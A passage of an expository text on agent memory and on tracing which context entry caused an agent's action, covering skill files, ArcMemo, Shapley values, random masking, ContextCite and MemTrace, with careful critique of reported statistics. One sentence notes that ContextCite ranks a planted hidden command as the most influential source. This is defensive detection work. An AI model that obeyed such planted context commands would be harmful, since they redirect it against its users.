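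A further test kept the agent's weights, θ, fixed after training on one game and let the agent write a new rulebook for another. An agent trained on Frozen Lake won 46.9% of Minesweeper games this way. Its weights still carried whatever the earlier training had taught it about reasoning and writing rules.

The rulebooks are easy to read and contain obvious mistakes. The printed rulebook for Frozen Lake describes a hazard as a wall that stops the player from moving, but a few lines later it describes walking into a hazard as losing the game. The contradiction may not have mattered, because an agent that avoids hazards does well under either rule.

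The Minesweeper rulebook gets the winning condition wrong. It requires a final board with no unrevealed cells and no revealed mines, which is impossible on any board with mines, because every mine is either revealed or unrevealed. Yet in a sample turn from the same paper, the model correctly reasons that it will win by revealing the last safe cell and leaving the mines covered. A reader who took the rulebook literally would have predicted a confused agent. Wang and colleagues call these rules "remarkably comprehensive and accurate". That is true of most of the lines, but the agent can play correctly even where its rulebook is wrong.

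### Skill files and instruction files

People write many entries by hand, especially for coding agents. A skill is a packaged set of instructions for one kind of task. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of such skills, define one as

S = (C, π, T, R)

C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the procedure, T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface, which consists of a name, parameters and a return value. For the lamp shop, C might be "a customer asks for a refund". The procedure π would look up the delivery date and count the days, T would be "the refund has gone out or the customer has received a reason", and R would take an order number and return a decision.

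A skill is a folder. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires it to contain a file called SKILL.md, with a name and description at the top and instructions below. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. To save space in the context window, the agent loads skills in stages. Anthropic explains that the agent starts with only the name and description of every installed skill, loads the full instructions when a task seems to match, and opens the other files if it needs them.

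The model selects a skill from a description of a sentence or two. If the description reads "handles returned goods", the agent may never open the skill for a customer who hasn't sent the item back yet. A log of opened files would show that the agent didn't open the skill, but not why the model passed over the description.

Instruction files for a code repository avoid that problem. AGENTS.md is a common format for these files, which hold build steps, style rules, security warnings and anything else a new teammate needs to know. According to a page on Mintlify, the format has no required fields, and any headings will do. A large project can have one file in each subfolder, and the agent reads the one nearest to the code it is editing. OpenAI's main repository had 88 AGENTS.md files at one point.

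When an agent's files are chosen by their location in a folder tree, a person can work out in advance which file the agent will get. The model that reads the file is still opaque. How much skill files and instruction files help depends heavily on who wrote them.

### One puzzle, three entries

The form of an entry affects what a person can learn from it. Ho, Si and colleagues (2025, *ARCMEMO*) built ArcMemo, a memory system for visual puzzles, with two different entry formats, which makes it useful for comparison. Each puzzle, taken from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

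Here is an invented puzzle of that kind, with R for red, B for blue, G for green and a dot for an empty cell:

```
Example 1               Example 2

R R B      R B G        B G G      G R B
R G B  ->  R B G        B G R  ->  G R B
R G B      R B .        G R R      G R .
           R . .                   G . .
```

The solution is to count the cells of each colour and draw one column per colour, with the tallest on the left. Suppose an agent first orders the columns by when each colour appears, reading row by row. This fits example 1, where the order is red, blue, green, but fails on example 2, where blue appears first but has the shortest column. The agent then sorts the columns by height, which fits both examples.

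A raw record would contain the grids, both programs and both test results. ArcMemo's open-ended format has just two fields, a situation and a suggestion, which together make a rule:

- Situation: the grid contains several colours in different amounts.
- Suggestion: count the cells of each colour and draw one column per colour, tallest first.

The other format, which Ho and colleagues call "program synthesis", produces program sketches. It would split this lesson into several entries, perhaps one for counting, one for drawing columns and one for sorting. The sorting entry could look like this:

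| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Sort objects |
| Description | Puts objects in order of some measured property |
| Kind | Routine (the other kinds are "type" and "structure") |
| Parameters | A list of objects; a routine that turns an object into a number; a direction, ascending or descending |
| Output type | A list of objects |
| Relevance cues | The output shows things in an order that their input positions do not explain |
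| Implementation notes | Measure every object before sorting |

One of the parameters is itself a routine, so the same entry can sort colours by number of cells, shapes by width or lines by length.

| Form | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | The grids, the code, and the evidence against ordering by first appearance | Any indication of which details matter elsewhere |
| Rule | A complete recipe and a condition for using it | The failed attempt, and the possibility of sorting without drawing columns |
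| Program sketch | One idea, with its variations as parameters | The counting, the columns, and the fact that this puzzle combined them |

Suppose a new puzzle requires the agent to arrange shapes from left to right by their number of holes. The raw record hardly resembles this puzzle. The situation described in the rule doesn't match it either, and following the rule's suggestion would lead the agent to draw columns. The sketch fits once the agent fills in "number of holes" as the measure.

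That flexibility makes tracing harder, because the more an entry leaves open, the more of the decision depends on the weights of the model that reads it. If the agent sorts the shapes in the wrong direction, a person who checks the sketch will find no error, since the sketch doesn't specify a direction. The rule includes the words "tallest first", which a person can find and change to "shortest first".

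Abstraction may also reduce performance. In a small test on ten puzzles, Ho and colleagues wrote very detailed entries by hand and had a model summarise them in stages. The most detailed version solved four, and the number generally fell as the entries became vaguer. But detailed entries are harder to match to new puzzles, so a designer has to balance detail against ease of matching.

### Reasons written after the fact

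An open-ended entry pairs a situation with a suggestion for what to do in it. To write one, ArcMemo gives a model the puzzle's inputs and outputs and the final solution, and asks it to construct a plausible sequence of observations and thoughts leading from the puzzle to the solution. A model then extracts the situation and the suggestion from this sequence. ArcMemo reconstructs the reasoning because commercial models often hide theirs, and even a visible trace may leave steps out. The situation in an entry therefore may not be what the solver noticed before it found the solution.

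In the colour puzzle, a reconstruction might start with the match between column heights and colour counts, then go straight to sorting by height. It would leave out the attempt to order colours by first appearance, even though the failure of that attempt led the agent to the answer.

In the main experiments, Ho and colleagues filled the memory from 160 Python solutions that other researchers had written by hand and kept it fixed during the test, so there was even less to record. A model generated the reasoning in those entries, which is a guess at how someone might have arrived at the code.

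The condition can still be good advice. It is a hypothesis about when the suggestion will help, and one can test it on new puzzles. But it isn't evidence of how anyone found the solution, so an auditor shouldn't cite it for that.

To prepare program sketches, ArcMemo now has a model rewrite finished code as pseudocode, a plain-language outline of the main operations, and then write the entries from that. When a model wrote entries directly from the code, it tended to record minor details of the implementation. For our puzzle, the pseudocode might be "count each colour; sort colours by count, largest first; draw a column for each". It would omit tricks for indexing the grid, which usually wouldn't matter. But if a solution depended on such a trick, the entry would lack it, and you would have to check the original code to find what was missing.

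The open-ended writer adds entries without consulting existing ones, so duplicates accumulate. The sketch-writing model receives a compressed version of the memory and can revise existing entries, for example by adding a parameter to "sort objects". This keeps the memory compact, but one entry may then derive from ten puzzles, and a developer needs its full history of changes to find out which puzzle introduced an error.

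### Selection by a reasoning model

Abstract entries are hard to find with an ordinary search. In early tests with the open-ended format, searching by embedding lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.22. The search favoured entries that shared words with the puzzle's description and kept returning a few very broad ones.

ArcMemo uses models to select entries. For open-ended entries, a model that can process images describes the puzzle in words, separating observations from guesses about the rule. A model then picks the entries whose situations best fit the puzzle.

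For program sketches, a reasoning model explores the puzzle at length before choosing. It looks for entries whose relevance cues match the puzzle, then tries to fill in their parameters. In the puzzle with the holes, it might pick "sort objects" first, notice that this needs a routine that returns a number, and look for one that counts holes. It uses the output types to work out which pieces can fit together.

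This kind of search can find an entry that shares no words with the puzzle. But a reasoning model may choose differently on a second run, whereas an embedding search over a fixed store gives the same result every time.

Ho and colleagues tested the system on 100 puzzles, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the solver. The model wrote a program for each puzzle and had two attempts. On a retry, it could revise a program that had failed on the examples. The cheatsheet in the table is their own version of Dynamic Cheatsheet, with a fixed memory.

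| Memory | Score without retries | Score with two retries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.17 | 69.00 |
| Cheatsheet | 57.67 | 71.33 |
| ArcMemo, open-ended | 56.67 | 67.67 |
| ArcMemo, program sketches | 59.33 | 70.83 |

The paper's headline gain of 7.5% is relative. The score rose 4.16 points, from 55.17 to 59.33, or about four more puzzles out of 100. The score without memory had a standard deviation of 3.18 points, so the gain is not much larger than the ordinary variation between runs. With two retries, the cheatsheet came out slightly ahead, and the open-ended format did worse than no memory.

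Selecting which program sketches to give the solver seems to have mattered. When it received all of them at once, its score without retries was 55.17, the same as with no memory.

Newer models score much higher. In December 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified a score of 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on a separate set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Strong models now have little room to improve on this benchmark, with or without a memory.

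Ho and colleagues also let the open-ended memory grow during the test, updating it every ten puzzles. This raised the score with two retries from 67.67 to 70.00, but without retries the score fell slightly, from 56.67 to 56.00. The order of the puzzles matters when the memory grows. If puzzle 12 produces the entry the agent uses to solve puzzle 40, the agent may fail puzzle 40 when it comes first or when the program runs both in the same batch. To explain that failure, a developer would need to know that the entry did not exist yet.

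Finally, they looked for signs that the entries had contributed to the successes. They compared the cheatsheet with the version of ArcMemo that delivers every sketch, and found that each had solved five puzzles the other had not. They then read the memories and found relevant notes for two of the cheatsheet's five puzzles and all five of ArcMemo's. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the entries caused the solutions. Broad entries such as "sort objects" are relevant to many puzzles, so someone looking for a match afterwards has a good chance of finding one even if the solver ignored that entry.

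## How can one find out which entry caused an action?

To prove that an entry caused an action, one has to change the entry, run the agent again and see whether it acts differently. Finding a relevant entry after a success isn't proof. Because such experiments cost money, it makes sense to begin with existing records.

### What logs and citations can establish

Logs record which entries reached the model and when, but not which of them it used. They can still be used to rule out some entries, such as a note written after the refusal it is supposed to have caused.

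Provenance records go further back, to an entry's origin. If they include its source, timestamp and transformation, the three things Ding and colleagues list, a developer who finds the wrong delivery date can tell whether a clerk typed it or a model introduced it while summarising the order.

In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues arrange such records as a graph, with separate links for evidence that supports a conclusion and events that influenced it. They point out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. At the shop, the warehouse note may have caused the refusal, although it gives no valid reason to refuse. Someone who looked only for entries that justify the refusal would miss the note.

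The agent's own citations have the same weakness. *ContextCite*, a 2024 paper on tracing answers to their sources, separates "corroborative" attribution, which finds text that supports a statement, from "contributive" attribution, which finds text that caused it. A citation can succeed at one and fail at the other. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers from its weights, and then cites a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct even though the document had no influence on the answer, and the output is the same as if the model had used it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that such citations could lead people in law or medicine to trust wrong information.

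Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how often this happens. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful. They also tested three search agents trained by rewarding correct answers. These agents added citations after the fact about as often as the model they came from, and one did so slightly more often.

### Removing one entry

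The simplest experiment removes one entry and reruns the agent. The entry's effect is the difference between two probabilities:

effect of e = P(refusal with all entries) − P(refusal with all entries except e)

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies this to agents that search in several steps. The run is copied from the log up to one step, where the agent gets only nine of the ten documents it retrieved and continues from there. Testing every document at every step takes ten replays per search, so a run with five searches takes 50.

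Removing a document from the list of search results leaves a gap. If someone deleted it from the store instead, the search would probably return an eleventh document in its place, so two things would change at once. Deleting from the store is still the right test for a developer who wants to know what will happen after a permanent deletion.

Chance is a bigger problem, because an agent can act differently on two runs with the same setup. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting when a memory has pushed an agent off course, runs three pairs of replays for each suspect memory. Both runs in a pair start from the same saved state and use the same random seed, but one uses a version of the memory that a model has rewritten to remove only the suspected influence. The method then uses the majority result from the three pairs to decide whether the memory was responsible.

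Three pairs are few enough to mislead by chance. Suppose the lamp agent pays in half its runs whatever the context holds, and the runs are independent. One time in four, the agent will refuse with the note present and pay with it absent, which makes the note look responsible. The probability that this happens in at least two of three pairs is 10/64, or about 16%. Sharing a seed should lower this figure but may not remove the problem.

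Removing an entry also shortens the prompt, which can change behaviour by itself. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each part of a skill file twice, once by deleting it and once by replacing it with neutral filler of the same length. If deletion changes the score but the filler does not, the change came from the shorter prompt rather than the missing content.

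### When either of two entries is enough

Removal fails when entries duplicate each other, as the 30-day rule and the manager's note do if either is enough to make the agent pay for the lamp. Compare them with a pair in which both entries are necessary, such as the rule and the delivery record. Write 1 for "pays" and 0 for "refuses":

| Entries in context | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
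|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

If either entry is enough on its own, removing A leaves the result at 1, so A scores 1 − 1 = 0. B also scores 0, so the payment seems to have no cause. If both are necessary, each scores 1 − 0 = 1, and the scores add up to 2 for a single payment.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players, avoids both results. It adds the entries one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the outcome:

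φ(e) = average over all orders of [v(entries before e, plus e) − v(entries before e)]

where v is the result in the table. For two entries there are two orders. If either is enough, the entry that comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Each comes first once, so each gets (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. If both are necessary, the entry that comes second adds the 1, and each again gets 1/2.

The credit now adds up to 1, but the two cases look the same. To stop a mistaken payment, a developer would have to correct both entries in the first case but only one in the second. The developer can't tell from the Shapley values alone which case applies, so they also need the results in the table.

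Li and colleagues tested this with artificial skills that contained known redundant and complementary pairs. As expected from the arithmetic, removing one part at a time gave the redundant pair zero and counted the complementary pair twice, while their version of the Shapley value recovered the planted roles. They also found a redundant pair in a real skill for editing spreadsheets, where removing either part alone barely affected the score but removing both clearly lowered it.

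They offer the totals as a further check. The body of the spreadsheet skill raised the success rate by 50.0 percentage points. The Shapley estimates for its parts added up to 47.9 points, and the single-removal scores added up to minus 50. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because for any order of the parts, the step-by-step changes must add up to the difference between the start and the end, even if the credit goes to the wrong parts. A harder test is to delete the lowest-valued parts first and see how long performance holds up. The Shapley ranking also beat single removal on this test, but by a small margin.

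Testing combinations of parts takes many runs. Li and colleagues count 40,800 for a skill with 50 parts, 40 tasks, ten random orders, and both deletion and filler. They reduce this to about 1,900, by their formula, by using eight tasks per order and stopping once the score reaches that of the full skill. *SkillShapley* (2026), which estimates the value of each step in a skill, notes that most methods of estimating Shapley values assume that trying a combination takes little compute.

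### Duplicates are common

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looked for repeated facts in long documents such as financial reports, where a sentence often restates a number from a chart. In one benchmark, about a fifth of the questions had a copy of the relevant fact outside the location marked as its source. The researchers then hid the evidence for questions that a model had answered correctly. Across four models, 41–56% of the answers stayed correct when the researchers hid only the marked location but became wrong when they hid every known copy. Hiding only the marked location would have wrongly suggested that these answers didn't depend on the fact.

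GPT-6.1 Sol still gave 53% of the answers after the researchers removed every known copy. The model may have learned the answers in training, inferred them from the rest of the document, or found copies the researchers had missed.

Yuan and colleagues describe a limit of every removal-based method. If entries A and B state the same fact, hiding A, B or both cannot show which one the model read. The Shapley value can't show this either, because it gives each entry 1/2 to divide credit fairly and doesn't measure what the model did.

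An agent also copies information into its own history as it works. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a web agent that chooses from a list of the actions available on a page. When they corrupted the list inside the model, the agent's choice changed only if it had no other source for the value it needed. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value earlier and could recover it from its history. Removing a refund rule at step 10 may likewise have no effect if the agent quoted the rule at step 3. A fair test has to remove the quotation too, or rerun the agent from the beginning without the rule.

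### Removing many entries at random

Testing a whole library one entry at a time is slow and misses duplicates. ASSAY, the method in *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), hides many entries at once instead. It works on libraries that an agent has built from experience. The paper calls the entries skills, but most are single rules, such as "For repeated side-effecting API calls, capture and check each response."

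The measurement has three steps:

1. The program draws 12 random selections from the library, called masks. Each rule has a 0.4 chance of being in each mask, independently of the other rules.
2. The agent attempts 15 development tasks with each mask, which makes 180 runs. Each run counts as 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. For every rule j and task i, the program compares the runs that included the rule with those that did not.

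The score is a difference in means:

C(j, i) = (success rate on task i with rule j) − (success rate on task i without rule j)

Because the masks are random, the other rules differ between the two groups only by chance, so the score is an unbiased estimate of the rule's average effect. All the rules share the same 180 runs, whereas removing each of the 103 rules in GPT-5.1's library separately and trying the 15 tasks once each time would take 1,545 runs.

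Suppose a rule is in five of the 12 masks. The agent succeeds at a task in four of those five runs, and in three of the seven runs without the rule. The score is 4/5 − 3/7 = 0.80 − 0.43 = 0.37, so the rule seems to help a lot. But the variance can be as high as

¼ × (1/5 + 1/7) = 0.086

since a result of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most ¼. The standard deviation is the square root, about 0.29, so the score is less than 1.3 standard deviations from zero. One can also count directly. If the rule did nothing, the seven successes would fall at random among the 12 masks, and at least four would land in the five that contain the rule 196 times in 792, or about a quarter of the time.

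Random masking detects duplicates. If either of two rules is enough, each matters only when the other is absent, which happens in 60% of masks, so each scores about 0.6. If both are necessary, each scores about 0.4. These scores depend on the mask probability, and they are measured on a much smaller library than the agent normally uses, because a mask keeps only about 41 of the 103 rules on average.

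### Do most rules both help and hurt?

Wang and colleagues report that for over 90% of GPT-5.1's 103 rules, the highest and lowest scores across the 15 tasks differed by more than 0.40. They conclude that nearly every rule helps with some tasks and hurts with others. One rule requires the agent to check that names in notes match a single contact before it requests money. This rule scored +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses, −0.67 on tasks that involved one app, and close to zero on average.

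This is plausible, since checking contacts wastes steps when contacts don't matter. But 15 noisy scores would have a large range even if the rule had no effect. The expected range of 15 independent, normally distributed scores is about 3.5 standard deviations, which is about 1.0 here (3.5 × 0.29). A threshold of 0.40 is therefore far too low to separate real differences from noise, and the contact rule's range of 1.17 is only a little more than noise would produce.

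The calculation assumes the maximum variance, which applies when the agent passes a task about half the time. Tasks that it always passes or always fails add no noise, but if only seven of the 15 tasks varied, the expected range would still be about 0.8. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their appendix, where they report a simulation in which pure noise passed the 0.40 threshold about 100% of the time. They also calculate that a test with 12 masks would detect a true effect of 0.30 only 38.5% of the time, while one with 50 masks, or 750 runs, would detect it 98% of the time.

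They therefore rely on other checks, several of which noise could also pass. In one, they redrew the 12 masks 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores each time. In 97.2% of the 287 cases where ASSAY had hidden a rule as harmful, the median recalculated score was still below its cut-off. This is expected because the recalculated scores cluster around the original score, whether it came from a real effect or luck. Only 4.2% of the cases passed when they required the whole 95% interval to lie below the cut-off.

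In another check, scores kept their sign in about 70% of redraws. Wang and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 50%, but the redraws reuse the original data, so they tend to reproduce its chance patterns. If the scores were only normally distributed noise, a redrawn score would still keep its sign about 75% of the time. Wang and colleagues also found that the hidden rules scored much lower than the others, but this is expected because ASSAY hides rules that score low.

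### What the results on new tasks add

New tasks are a better test, because luck in the 180 runs should not carry over to them. For each new task, ASSAY finds the eight most similar development tasks and averages each rule's scores on them, giving more weight to closer matches. It hides any rule whose average is below −0.10. Averaging eight scores reduces the noise to a standard deviation of about 0.10, the same size as the cut-off, so the method will still hide some harmless rules.

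Wang and colleagues tested it on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate nine simulated consumer apps, and on the retail part of τ-bench, where they serve simulated customers. The table gives the gain in percentage points over the same kind of agent without a library.

| Model | AppWorld, 168 normal tasks | AppWorld, 417 harder tasks | τ-bench retail, 115 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +6.6 | +4.3 | +7.0 |
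| GPT-5.1 | +15.5 | +13.9 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | +8.9 | +13.6 | +5.9 |
| GPT-4o | +22.6 | +10.8 | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +14.2 | +22.3 | +2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +5.4 | +5.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +8.4 | +5.5 | +8.7 |

These gains come from the whole package, which includes five hand-written templates that ASSAY never hides. On the normal AppWorld tasks, GPT-5.1 rose from 61.9% to 67.9% with the templates, to 69.9% after ASSAY reorganised the library, and to 77.4% when ASSAY also hid rules task by task. The last step, which depends most directly on the scores, added 7.5 points, or about 13 tasks.

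In the most convincing check, Wang and colleagues hid the rules with the best scores instead of the worst, and performance fell by 4.7 points. Hiding high-scoring rules also shortens the prompt, so a shorter prompt can't explain why hiding low-scoring ones helped. The scores must contain some information about which rules help.

However, at least one of the paper's success rates is wrong. On the harder AppWorld tasks, the paper gives GPT-5.1 rates of 88.9%, 68.7% and 71.3% at the three levels of difficulty but 66.4% overall, and an overall rate cannot be lower than the rate at every level.

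I trust the scores as a rough guide for choosing among a hundred rules, which is how ASSAY uses them. They are poor evidence about any single rule on a single task, and they don't establish that 90% of rules both help and hurt. They also provide little evidence about individual actions. In one example, an agent had to buy a coffee grinder small enough for a countertop. It failed with the full library and succeeded after ASSAY hid two rules, one of them about checking playback on Spotify. Because ASSAY hid both at once, the comparison doesn't show which one mattered.

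### Attributing one response to parts of its context

To explain one refusal, a developer needs a method that works on a single response. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) also removes parts of the context at random, but it keeps the original response fixed instead of generating a new one, and measures the probability the model assigns to that response under each reduced context. A probability contains much more information than a single success or failure, and measuring it takes one pass through the model.

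The method divides the context into sources, usually sentences, and includes each with probability ½. It converts each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), called the logit, which can take any value. It then fits a linear model:

logit of P(response) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + ... + w_d v_d

Here v_i is 1 if source i is present and 0 if not, and the weight w_i is that source's attribution score. If the lamp refusal had a probability of 0.95 with the warehouse note and 0.05 without it, regardless of what else was in the context, the logits would be 2.94 and −2.94, and the note would score 5.89.

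Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 passes to estimate the weights for a context with 98 sentences, one weight per sentence. They used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most of the weights to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. On three sets of reading tasks, their method with 32 passes consistently matched or beat simpler methods, including scoring sources by the model's attention weights or gradients.

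ContextCite also found planted instructions, a case similar to the warehouse note. When a hidden command in the context controlled the response, the method ranked that command as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

A linear model cannot represent a case where either of two entries is enough to cause the action, and Yuan and colleagues found that this kind of attribution splits the credit among copies. This attribution also requires the probability of the exact response, which a developer can calculate for an open-weight model but may not be able to get from a company that sells access to a closed one.

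Several later methods reduce the computation needed. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up single removal by reusing earlier calculations, testing large blocks of text before smaller ones, and substituting a smaller model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns to use attention weights to predict the effects of removal, because the raw weights work for some models but are very inaccurate for others. *SelfCite* (2025) uses removal to train models to give better citations.

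In the newest work, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of removing each token (a word or piece of a word) from the prompt. Doing this directly for 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 evaluations. The number their algorithm needs doesn't depend on the prompt's length. It is proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, where ε is the acceptable error. They also prove that no algorithm of the same general kind can do fundamentally better.

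The guarantee depends on "stability", which roughly means that complicated interactions between many tokens contribute very little. Liaw and colleagues found signs of this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on a simple retrieval task. But the algorithm estimates the effect of single removals, so duplicated text scores close to zero even when the estimate is accurate.

These methods explain a response from the context at that moment. In a long conversation, the text that caused the refusal may be the agent's own earlier message, which came from an entry several steps back. *Tokengeist* (2026) follows such chains by repeating the attribution at each earlier turn. Each link takes 64 passes over the conversation with ContextCite and one with attention weights.

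### Tracing a failure through the memory system

Sometimes the entry that caused an error results from an earlier error. For example, a memory system may store a delivery date correctly, then overwrite it with a wrong one during an update weeks later. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding the operation that went wrong.

Recording statements added to the memory system's code make each run produce a graph. Its nodes are either pieces of data, such as a message or a stored memory, or operations, such as extracting, updating or retrieving. Edges connect each operation to the data it used and produced. Unlike a flat log of the same events, the graph shows which update overwrote which memory.

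The aim is to find the earliest operation that was both faulty and decisive. An operation is decisive if the answer would have been right with its output corrected and every later step carried out perfectly. This definition is counterfactual, but nobody tests it by rerunning the system, because Deng and colleagues consider replays too expensive and a later step might fail even after the repair. Instead, a language model follows the graph and judges each operation, so the verdict is an informed opinion.

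People identified the faulty operation in each of 160 failures from four memory systems. GPT-5.4 identified the same operation in 18.75% of cases when it read a flattened log, 38.13% when it followed the graph, and 46.25% when it could search the records of operations by keyword. Following the graph took about 1.9 million tokens and four minutes per failure, and searching took 0.3 million tokens and one minute.

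All three methods start from a known correct answer, which a company may not have for a real customer. They are also wrong more often than right. The diagnoses were still useful in aggregate. When Deng and colleagues used them to decide which of a memory system's instructions to rewrite, the system's score rose from 59.08% to 66.70%, whereas rewriting without a diagnosis lowered it from 59.08% to 44.73%.

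Other tools rerun the agent. According to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), CausalFlow replaces a suspect step with a feasible alternative and checks whether the failure becomes a success. People can also label a transcript by hand or with a model, as *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) does to separate entries that an agent acted on from those it only received.

### Choosing a method for one refusal

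| Method | Cost | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and provenance | No extra runs | What reached the model in one case, and when |
| The agent's citations | No extra runs | One statement, unreliably |
| Removing one entry | Six runs per entry in *DriftGuard* | One action |
| Shapley values | About 1,900 runs for 50 parts with the shortcuts of Li and colleagues | An average over tasks |
| Random masking | 180 runs per model for Wang and colleagues | An average over random selections of rules |
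| ContextCite | 32 or more passes through the model | One response |
| MemTrace | 0.3 to 1.9 million tokens, no replays | One failure, in a model's judgement |

Suppose the shop can replay the lamp conversation. Ten runs with the warehouse note and ten without it would usually show whether the note caused the refusal. If the agent refused in nine of the runs with the note and one of the runs without it, a difference at least that large in the same direction would occur about once in 1,800 tries if the note had no effect. If the context holds 30 entries, testing them all this way would take 310 runs, ten with the full context and ten more for each entry removed.

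If one entry is responsible, the shop can find it faster by removing half of the remaining candidates at a time. If the refusals stop, the entry is in the removed half; otherwise it is in the other half. This takes 60 runs: five rounds of ten, plus ten with the full context. If the refusals continue whichever half is removed, each half may contain a copy of the cause, or the cause may be in the weights. Removing all 30 entries would help distinguish these two cases.

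## Do agents act on the content of what they retrieve?

Agents usually depend on full records of the steps in earlier tasks, but they often seem to ignore the content of short lessons drawn from those records. Zhao and colleagues, who call the records "raw experience" and the lessons "condensed experience", concluded this by corrupting agents' stored entries in several ways and measuring how often the agents still succeeded. This matters for tracing because people can check a list of lessons much faster than a pile of records.

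### Four agents and nine sets of tasks

The study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory. G-Memory gives a team of agents a shared memory containing lessons and two kinds of raw experience: example runs collected beforehand and records the agents gather as they work.

| Design | Experience delivered | Tasks | Models |
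|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Raw and condensed | HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia articles), ALFWorld (simulated household chores), WebShop (a simulated shop) | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, seven Qwen3 models |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Raw and condensed | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), Game of 24, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro (hard science and engineering questions) | GPT-4o |
| ReasoningBank | Condensed only | WebArena (tasks on simulated websites) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, two Qwen3 models |
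| G-Memory | Raw and condensed | FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia), ALFWorld | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, one Qwen3 model |

The paper names six closed models and seven versions of the open-weight model Qwen3, for a total of 13. The abstract gives this total, but the description of the set-up incorrectly gives 10. No model ran in all four designs.

Zhao and colleagues either removed the experience section from the prompt altogether or changed it in one of these ways:

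| Change | Applied to | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Both | The heading that announces the experience, with nothing under it |
| Irrelevant | Both | Records of unrelated tasks, or sentences such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Shuffle | Raw | The same steps in random order |
| Corrupt | Condensed | The lesson with parts of it altered |
| Filler | Condensed | Strings of symbols such as "$$$ ###" |

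These changes differ in severity. In the paper's example of shuffling, the agent sees an earlier run in which the final answer comes before the searches that led to it. The example of corruption is much milder. The original lesson is to look up a person's exact name or title when search results are ambiguous. The corrupted version replaces "title" and a few other words with error markers, but the advice is still easy to understand. An agent that does equally well with this version may therefore still be reading the lesson. The irrelevant and filler versions are better tests because they contain no useful advice.

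### Spoiled records and spoiled lessons

With ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, removing or corrupting the raw records substantially lowered success on most tasks. Most changes to the lessons made little or no difference.

G-Memory shows the contrast most clearly. With the largest Qwen3 model, its team of agents completed 78.4% of the 134 ALFWorld chores. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the example runs with irrelevant ones, success fell to 47.8%, or 41 fewer chores. Replacing the lessons with meaningless symbols reduced it only to 77.6%, or one fewer chore. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the records that the agents had gathered themselves reduced success from 75.4% to 47.0%, so the order of the steps clearly affected that model's performance.

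Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53 of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly with intact lessons, and between 47 and 56 with spoiled ones. If each of two independent runs has about an even chance of answering each question correctly, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about seven points. The study can therefore rule out a large average effect of the lessons here, but not an effect of a few points.

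Raw records also help in a way unrelated to what the agent learned from experience, because they show exactly how to write an action, such as a search command in the format the program accepts. A lesson about ambiguous names doesn't show this. A spoiled record can also mislead the agent. In one of the paper's irrelevant records, the task is to find the birthplace of a singer's father, but the agent searches for two mathematicians and answers "yes". An agent that imitates this record is depending on its content, but the resulting drop in success doesn't measure how much the original record helped.

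### Lessons that help whatever they say

ReasoningBank gives agents lessons without raw records, so it can test whether the agents neglected their lessons only because they had better material beside them. Removing the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on all four groups of WebArena tasks, so the agent benefited from having them. But replacing them with corrupted lessons, irrelevant lessons or strings of symbols lowered success only slightly, and sometimes raised it. Gemini 3 Pro and the two Qwen3 models showed a similar pattern.

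One can split the benefit of an entry into two parts:

success with entries − success without = (entries − filler) + (filler − nothing)

The first bracket is the effect of the content, and the second is the effect of having some text there. For ReasoningBank, the second effect accounts for nearly all of the average benefit. An auditor who knew only that success drops when the lessons are removed would wrongly conclude that the advice in them was working.

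Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent responds to superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text. Alternatively, ReasoningBank's instruction to discuss each lesson may make the agent think more carefully, even when the lesson is nonsense. The researchers did not test these explanations separately.

### Two sets of questions where nothing mattered

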